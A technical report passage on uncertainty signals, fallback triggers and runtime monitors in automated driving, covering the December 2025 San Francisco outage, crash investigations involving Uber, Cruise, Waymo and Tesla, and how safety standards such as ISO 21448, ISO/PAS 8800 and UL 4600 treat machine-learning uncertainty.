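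Path optimisation took about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors added, the total stayed below half a second, which the paper describes as fast enough for real-time use. However, the simulated car moved in steps of 0.125 seconds, so a calculation that took nearly half a second would finish several steps late. The method also does not account for how other drivers react to the car, the problem that repeated calibration addresses.

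### Designing a trigger

Planning margins can't help when the detector has missed an object or the forecaster can no longer predict the traffic. The car then needs to trigger a fallback, and the first design choice is which signal to use. The signal should rise before errors that would change the car's path. It should respond to uncertainty about whether a person is standing beside a parked vehicle, but it rarely needs to respond to uncertainty about whether the vehicle is a van or a truck. Candidates include disagreement about the chosen path and the output of a monitor such as TRIM, which predicts missed road users.

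At 10 frames per second, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate gives 1,800 false alarms an hour. At the same frame rate, TRIM would raise about 8,600 an hour, even with a threshold that caught only half of the frames with a miss.

Requiring the signal to persist over several frames removes many false alarms but delays the response. The table counts every frame in which the rule is met. The first column of alarm figures assumes that false alarms in successive frames are independent. The second assumes that 80% of falsely flagged frames are followed by another, as might happen while the car passes an unusual shopfront.

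| Consecutive frames required | Alarms per hour, independent | Alarms per hour, correlated | Added delay (s) | Distance at 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 1,440 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1,152 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 737 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 242 | 0.9 | 12.5 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 26 | 1.9 | 26.4 |

Requiring an alarm to persist for three frames would eliminate nearly all false alarms if the errors were independent. With correlated errors, even a delay of almost two seconds leaves 26 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last in recorded drives before they choose a persistence rule.

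Requiring a warning to persist across frames can also suppress correct warnings. If the signal has an 80% chance of flagging a real failure in each frame, independently of other frames, the chance of three flags in a row within the first five frames is 72%. Requiring flags in any three of five frames raises the chance of a warning to 94%, but if false flags are also independent, false alarms increase from 4.5 to 42 an hour.

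The maximum safe delay depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard. At 50 km/h, braking at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 32 metres. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away, that leaves 28 metres, or about two seconds, for detection, persistence and every other delay. If the pedestrian first comes into view at 30 metres, the car has to brake harder, because moderate braking would take too long to stop it even with no delay.

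A graded response reduces this conflict. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance from 32 to 12 metres, and the car can speed up again if the alarm was false. A signal that exceeds a low threshold for two or three frames may be enough to trigger this slowdown. Stopping in traffic or calling a remote operator is more disruptive, so it should require a stronger or longer signal. The threshold for resuming normal speed should be lower than the one for slowing down, so that a signal hovering around one value doesn't make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly.

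### When the fallback fails

The planners described above controlled cars only in simulation, and the speed-cutting classifier ran only on test tracks. Filos and colleagues also used nuScenes recordings of real streets, where the planner's choices had no effect on the traffic. The clearest evidence from public roads about the fallback itself comes from a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

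A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had more than 800 robotaxis in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, and had designed them to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also confirms that the cars sometimes ask a person to check before they proceed, and that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

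Waymo gave public officials the same explanation. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* summarises a hearing at which Waymo cited a surge in requests that slowed both remote assistance and its hotline for first responders. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo largely repeated this account to the California Public Utilities Commission and acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. These records confirm what Waymo told officials but do not independently measure the backlog.

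City officials cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the December outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, and more than 60 cars had to be moved by hand. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some cars may have stopped elsewhere or in ordinary congestion. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes a 53-minute wait on at least one call. One of the mayor's text messages, sent at 5:46 p.m. and quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), was about a robotaxi blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

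Asking for confirmation may be sensible for a single car at a dark signal, but it fails when many cars send requests at once, because they share the same remote staff. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, so if 400 cars send requests at the same time, the last one waits 20 minutes. Waymo's account doesn't give its staffing or waiting times. Stopped cars can also make the problem worse by blocking other cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

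Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. That distinction helps assign responsibility, but a trigger that relies on remote help is only as dependable as the supply of that help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

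Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests for confirmation, but it also removes some human checks. The safety of this change depends on how often the cars are wrong when they proceed on their own, and Waymo's account does not include that figure. The account also omits what makes a car ask for confirmation, so the outage is evidence about remote assistance but not about any particular uncertainty estimate.

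In November 2026, several Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it withdrew the whole service before more storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Withdrawing the fleet in advance avoids stranding cars in the road, but it requires a warning, such as a weather forecast, and a substation fire comes without one.

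## Unstable classification and misplaced confidence in crash investigations

Crash investigations are the main public evidence of how perception and prediction errors affect driving in traffic. They contain little about uncertainty because the published records mostly include the software's conclusions without the underlying probabilities.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 71 km/h with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the vehicle's data. The software classified unknown objects as "other."

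| Seconds before impact | Class | Path history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR) | None, treated as a new object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Since 4.2 | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Dropped at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
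| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Since 2.6 | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its history and from a goal that depended on its class. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along that lane, and it gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each change of class erased the history that showed her walking across the road, and the new class gave her a wrong goal or none. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the software could predict from their velocity that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

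Based on NTSB's figures for her starting position and the lane widths, she walked about 9 metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. If the tracker had kept that velocity, a forecast made 2.5 seconds before impact would have put her about 4 metres further across by the time of impact, in the car's lane. The car was about 48 metres away when that forecast would have been made, and needed about 42 metres to stop within its own braking limits. These are estimates from the published speeds, not NTSB findings, but they suggest that a simple constant-velocity forecast could have prevented the crash.

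Uber later reran the sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its class changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained many other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

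The same NTSB report shows at least seven changes of class in 4.4 seconds but gives no class probabilities, position covariances or mode probabilities. The class scores may have been nearly even, but a classifier can also switch between "vehicle" at 0.95 and "other" at 0.95. In that case, a confidence threshold would have missed the problem.

A monitor that counted these changes in classification could have sent the planner a request to slow down about three seconds before impact. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because the NTSB doesn't report how often harmless objects changed class in the same way. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company probably had the data to estimate that rate. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a monitor that checked only for faults would not have raised an alert.

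### Braking and supervision in Tempe

The software's braking response was also flawed. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it rechecked the hazard. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

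In Tempe, the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately would have reduced this only to 50–56 km/h, because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. The delay made the crash worse, but the system had already lost most of the available time to wrong forecasts when the delay began.

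Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because its own radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and that Uber had done too little about people's tendency to stop watching automation that rarely fails. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. An alert triggered by the unstable classification might have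 made her look up sooner, but there is no way to tell from the record whether she would have braked in time.

### What the Cruise car inferred about its collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The published version of Exponent's review is a redacted 86-page document (Koopman, 2024).

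Exponent found that before the collision, the Cruise robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The robotaxi slowed slightly and struck her at 30 km/h, according to Smart Cities Dive. She then dropped out of the LiDAR object detector's view, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

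Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that made the car continue instead of making an emergency stop. The software failed to detect where the woman was. It classified the frontal impact as a side collision, for which its response was to pull over. It also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The car therefore moved off at up to 12 km/h and dragged her about 6 metres. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera the whole time. Fox Business, citing the review, reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her, and that the sensors had no faults.

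These accounts describe the car's conclusions but give no probabilities for them. The software may have given "side collision" a score of 0.99, or scored it only slightly higher than a frontal impact. The pull-over was a fallback, so a trigger that only decided when to leave normal driving would not have helped, and the car also needed to check whether it was safe to move.

The contradiction between the track and the collision report would have been a useful signal. The car had been tracking a pedestrian who disappeared at the moment of an impact, and nothing showed that she had moved clear. The detector can't detect a person under the car, so missed detections there should not lower the track's existence probability. A rule that kept the car stationary until something accounted for the missing pedestrian would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. This is an inference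 from the published sequence of events, and any simulations Exponent ran might complicate it.

A human check might also have helped, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening.

### The towed pickup

Waymo's February 2024 recall concerned a towed pickup that its cars had detected but whose movement they predicted wrongly. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit it at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

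Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 444 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The form's fields for the cause of the defect and for any warning that can occur both read "not reported". The report contains no forecast paths or mode probabilities, so it is unclear whether the cars gave the true path a low probability or left it out.

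Comparing recent forecasts with the pickup's actual movement could have exposed the error. The recall report doesn't give the pickup's speed or angle, so suppose a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second with its body turned 20° from its direction of travel. A forecast that follows the body's heading is 3.4 metres off to the side after one second, and it repeats that error in the same direction every second. De Vita and colleagues look for errors of this general kind by forecasting the recent past. The car could then have widened its forecast or dropped further back.

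The second collision also shows why a fleet's errors are not independent, since both cars ran software with the same defect. Information from the first collision could have protected the second car only if it had arrived within minutes.

### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a runtime monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-based driver assistance system that requires the driver to supervise. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect degraded camera vision and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility.

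NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes.

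NHTSA (2026) estimates that the engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The regulator was also examining six more crashes for a possible link, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays Reuters reporting.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The regulator wants to know how the system identifies obscured vision and gives "confidence scores, sensor status monitoring" as examples. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how much time passes between when an obstruction first appears, when the system recognises it, when it alerts the driver and when it hands over control. Tesla had until 12 August to answer, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the news site Electrek. The report describes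 an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

The regulator found that warnings came late or not at all, but its findings don't show whether the monitor's score stayed low in glare and dust or rose without reaching the threshold. If the score stayed low, the monitor needs better inputs, and if it rose, a lower threshold might be enough, though it would cause more false alarms. The monitor could also use the sudden loss of a vehicle ahead as a signal, but this would not help where FSD never detected that vehicle. Radar could help whether FSD lost the vehicle or never detected it, because radar doesn't depend on visible light.

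The July letter is the clearest recent official reference to perception confidence, but it is a question rather than a disclosure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo's school-bus recall, is more typical. It describes the defect in terms of the cars' behaviour. After stopping for a school bus, they moved off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

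### Why these cases give no rate

Calculating a crash rate for FSD in reduced visibility, or a failure rate for its monitor, requires the distance driven with FSD engaged in those conditions. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million Teslas gives neither rate, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD or seldom encounter fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but that request does not separate the mileage by visibility. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

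Crash records also leave out encounters that ended safely. Suppose unstable classification preceded every collision with a pedestrian but also occurred in one of every 1,000 safe encounters. With a million safe encounters for each collision, a monitor for unstable classification would give 1,000 false warnings for every correct one, yet it would look perfect to anyone who studied only the collisions. The records also omit confident errors that caused no crash, so they can't be used to estimate what share of such errors ends in harm.

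To judge an uncertainty signal after a crash, investigators would need these logs, with synchronised times:

- the raw sensor data, the software version and the thresholds in use;
- every candidate detection, including those the software discarded, with its full class probabilities and box variances;
- each track's covariance, existence probability and matches, with a link between old and new tracks when the software resets one;
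- all forecast modes and their probabilities, including earlier forecasts that investigators can compare with what happened;
- the raw score of each runtime monitor, the plan the car chose, and every alert or request for remote help.

The July letter requests some of this, including vehicle data logs, video, the planned path and the number of alerts before each crash. Its list of crash data does not mention class probabilities or raw monitor scores, although a general request for other data on detection performance might cover them. Storage is a weak reason not to keep the probabilities, since 200 objects, ten classes and ten frames a second, at four bytes per number, take up about 0.3 gigabytes an hour.

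Investigators would need the same kinds of logs from a random sample of ordinary driving, matched for place, light and weather. Otherwise they could show that a signal rose before a crash but not how often it rises when nothing is wrong.

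## What safety standards ask of machine-learning uncertainty

Safety standards could require developers to collect evidence about uncertainty before a crash. The main documents for automated driving call for evidence about perception and for monitoring after release, but their public text lets developers choose the uncertainty signal, threshold and test.

### Current editions and legal force

ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken camera or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part works as designed. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers such hazards. Its first edition, from June 2022, is still current, although ISO had a working draft of its replacement by July 2026.

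ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a full standard, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Part 2* on general requirements.

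UL 4600 concerns the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Its third edition dates from March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision, so it isn't designed for supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD.

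All three documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The British standards body BSI (2022) described ISO 21448 as "potentially being cited" in UN vehicle regulations. A citation would make the standard one way to meet the requirements for type approval (an authority's approval of a vehicle model), but manufacturers would not necessarily have to use it.

The UN rules can be binding. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. This regulation, No. 185, sets conditions for type approval. A parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs'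 *ADS* (2026) lists its main requirements as a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

Shortly before adoption, the drafters also changed Regulation 185's requirements for fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). These requirements probably matter most for detecting performance limits, but the summary doesn't give their wording, so it's unclear from the summary whether a car must estimate how reliable its own perception is.

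### Requirements, guidance and examples

ISO sells the clause text of its documents, and the free previews show which topics a document covers but not how strict its requirements are. The previews do show which annexes ISO marks "informative", meaning that they contain guidance and examples rather than requirements. In ISO's August 2024 draft of PAS 8800, the headings on out-of-distribution data, distribution shift and confidence calibration all appear in Annex G, which is informative.

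Clause 9.5.2, in the main body of PAS 8800, covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". "Uncertainty" here may mean more than the uncertainty of a network's output. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also uses the word for what developers can't know about an open-ended environment. The clause's heading therefore doesn't establish that a detector must output calibrated probabilities.

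ISO explains in the introduction to PAS 8800 that it can't set detailed requirements because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. PAS 8800 instead sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project must build itself. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level standards, including ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving systems, which was still in preparation in December 2024. ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of PAS 8800, but the description includes no specific rule on detecting performance limits.

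**Data coverage.** PAS 8800 has the most on data coverage, with a full clause on datasets that includes a safety analysis of the data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that PAS 8800 also recommends deriving safety requirements partly from a definition of the input space, the range of inputs the network must handle. ISO 21448 addresses coverage through driving scenarios, with separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. UL 4600 covers data integrity, according to Underwriters Laboratories (2020).

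ISO 21448 is mainly about performance limits. ISO (2022) defines a performance insufficiency as a technical limitation, such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. Developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then a validation target to show that they have met it. ISO's examples are one accident per "X km" and no hazardous behaviour during a "Y hour" run, so developers choose the numbers themselves.

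The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists two papers on Bayesian uncertainty in neural networks, but listing them does not make their methods a requirement. PAS 8800 covers calibration in Annex G and has a clause on metrics and thresholds in its main body. The public descriptions of UL 4600 do not include a calibration metric.

**Runtime monitoring.** ISO 21448 defines fallback to include the response to a detected functional insufficiency, and gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example. This response requires something to detect the problem, but the definition doesn't specify what. PAS 8800 has a clause on technical safety measures during operation, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes runtime monitoring of AI behaviour in its lifecycle.

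Both ISO documents have clauses on the period after release. PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and developers can turn weaknesses found on the road into new requirements. UL 4600 covers the processes for building and evaluating a safety argument over a product's life. Its scope statement, in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the standard's requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and its lists of points to consider as incomplete. Completing the lists is therefore not enough for a developer to show that a vehicle is safe.

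### A safety argument for slowing in fog

A developer might claim that "the vehicle slows when fog makes pedestrian detection unreliable". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides general templates for arguing such claims, including one for a safety monitor around a machine-learning component. The table shows where each part of the fog claim would probably belong, judging from the documents' public headings and scope statements.

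| Part of the argument | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Analysis of triggering conditions (7.3) | Input space definition (9.5.3) | Specified operating environment |
| Calibration evidence | Sensing verification (10.3) | Metrics and thresholds (9.5.5), guidance in Annex G | Evidence for the safety case |
| Missed-warning rate | Validation target (3.33) | Evaluation of safety-related performance (12.5.6) | Autonomy validation |
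| Response test | Integrated system verification (10.6) | AI system safety validation (12.5.7) | Testing |
| Monitoring after release | Operation phase (13) | Field data and re-evaluation (14.5, 14.7) | Lifecycle processes |

The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative and don't come from the standards.

**Triggering condition.** "Fog" is too vague to test, so the developer might specify night fog with visibility below 100 metres. The performance insufficiency is the shorter distance at which the detector still finds pedestrians reliably. If that distance is d, the car's reaction delay is t and its braking is a, the highest speed v from which it can stop in time satisfies:

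d = vt + v²/(2a)

With d = 20 metres, t = 1 second and a = 3 m/s², v is 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. "The vehicle slows" then becomes "the vehicle slows to 30 km/h". If this fog lies outside the operational design domain, the car also needs to start its fallback.

**Calibration evidence.** If the monitor estimates the probability that the detector is missing a pedestrian, the developer checks its calibration by comparing these estimates with actual misses in labelled recordings of real, not simulated, fog. If the car only checks whether the estimate exceeds a threshold, the error rates at that threshold matter more than calibration.

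**Missed-warning rate.** This is the share of detector failures for which the car gets no warning:

missed-warning rate = (failures without a warning) / (all failures)

If a monitor warns of all 59 independent detector failures in a test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of failures, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the detector fails to detect the pedestrian in one of every ten foggy encounters, collecting 59 failures takes about 590 encounters. If the monitor misses one failure, the test needs 93 failures to support the same claim. The developer also has to limit false warnings, because a monitor that always warns never misses a failure.

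A response test checks whether the car slows soon enough for a correct warning to be useful. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 3 m/s² after a one-second delay takes 2.9 seconds and about 34 metres. The developer can set limits on this time and distance before testing the whole vehicle, and should include both sudden fog banks and fog that thickens gradually. A pedestrian who is already within those 34 metres may remain unprotected.

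After release, the developer can use late detections to partly replace the labels that cars on the road lack. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 12 metres on an open road, the detector probably missed that person at 20 metres, and the developer can check the log to see whether the monitor had issued a warning. This method won't find pedestrians whom the car never detects, so the developer also needs to label a random sample of foggy drives. The threshold needs to be tested again whenever the developer changes the camera or retrains the detector.

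The argument fails if any of these parts fails. For example, a well-calibrated signal doesn't help if the planner doesn't use it. NHTSA's findings on late or missing visibility warnings in Teslas concern the same kind of claim.

### Can an uncertainty estimate count as a safety mechanism?

A safety mechanism detects or controls a failure before it causes harm. A variance head shares weights, training data and sensor input with the detector it checks, so one cause can make the detector miss a pedestrian and also keep the estimated uncertainty low.

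One argument for accepting such estimates is that the standards don't exclude learned safety mechanisms. PAS 8800 explicitly covers AI used "as a safety mechanism". ISO 26262 lists ways to detect errors in software, including plausibility checks, external monitoring and diverse software design. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that the mechanisms in ISO 26262 can generally work as well for machine-learning components as for conventional ones, though some need special consideration.

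ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Developers can split a demanding requirement between redundant elements with lower levels, but only if the elements are "sufficiently independent", as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) also bases this splitting on redundancy and diversity. An uncertainty estimate computed from the detector's own features is a poor candidate for a redundant element because it depends on the detector.

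Suppose that in fog the detector misses the pedestrian in a share p of encounters, and the monitor stays silent in the same share. If the two failures have a correlation ρ, the share of encounters in which both happen is:

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the detector and the monitor fail together in 1% of encounters if their failures are independent, and in 5.5% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the monitor raises no alarm in 55% of the encounters in which the detector misses the pedestrian, compared with 10% of encounters overall.

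Separate weights remove only some of the shared causes:

| Signal | Shares weights | Shares training data | Shares sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head or dropout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | No | Usually | Yes |
| Learned activation monitor | Partly, because it uses the detector's activations | Often | Yes |
| Comparison of camera and LiDAR detectors | No | Often the same drives | No |
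| Visibility sensor with a fixed rule | No | No | No |

Different types of sensors can fail together. Fog, for example, affects both cameras and LiDAR. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that using different sensor principles can often reduce shared causes of insufficient performance but can't eliminate them. ISO 21448 allows for this problem in its definition of a multiple-point functional insufficiency, in which weaknesses in several elements together cause a hazard, and a single triggering condition can activate all of those weaknesses.

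*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor with formally specified rules, which engineers can verify more easily than a neural network. This makes the monitor's logic more trustworthy, but the information it receives may still be wrong or incomplete. For example, a rule that checks the distance to every detected pedestrian can't react to one the detector missed.

A changing uncertainty estimate is also difficult to include in a conventional safety analysis. According to *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), analyses under traditional standards usually fix failure probabilities at design time. The paper distinguishes 100% uncertainty, which means that nobody knows whether a failure is present, from a 100% failure probability, which means that one definitely is. Developers can avoid the difficulty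 by using the measured missed-warning rate as the fixed number in the analysis, whatever the monitor's score means.

That measurement also settles part of the dispute. If engineers count warnings only among real detector failures, the result already reflects any correlation between warnings and failures, so they don't need to assume independence. A variance head that passed such a test in fog could reasonably count as a safety mechanism for fog. Passing would not justify lowering the detector's own integrity level, because the test provides little evidence about untested conditions, where shared weights and training data are most dangerous. A visibility sensor is more independent, but it can't reveal an unfamiliar pedestrian.
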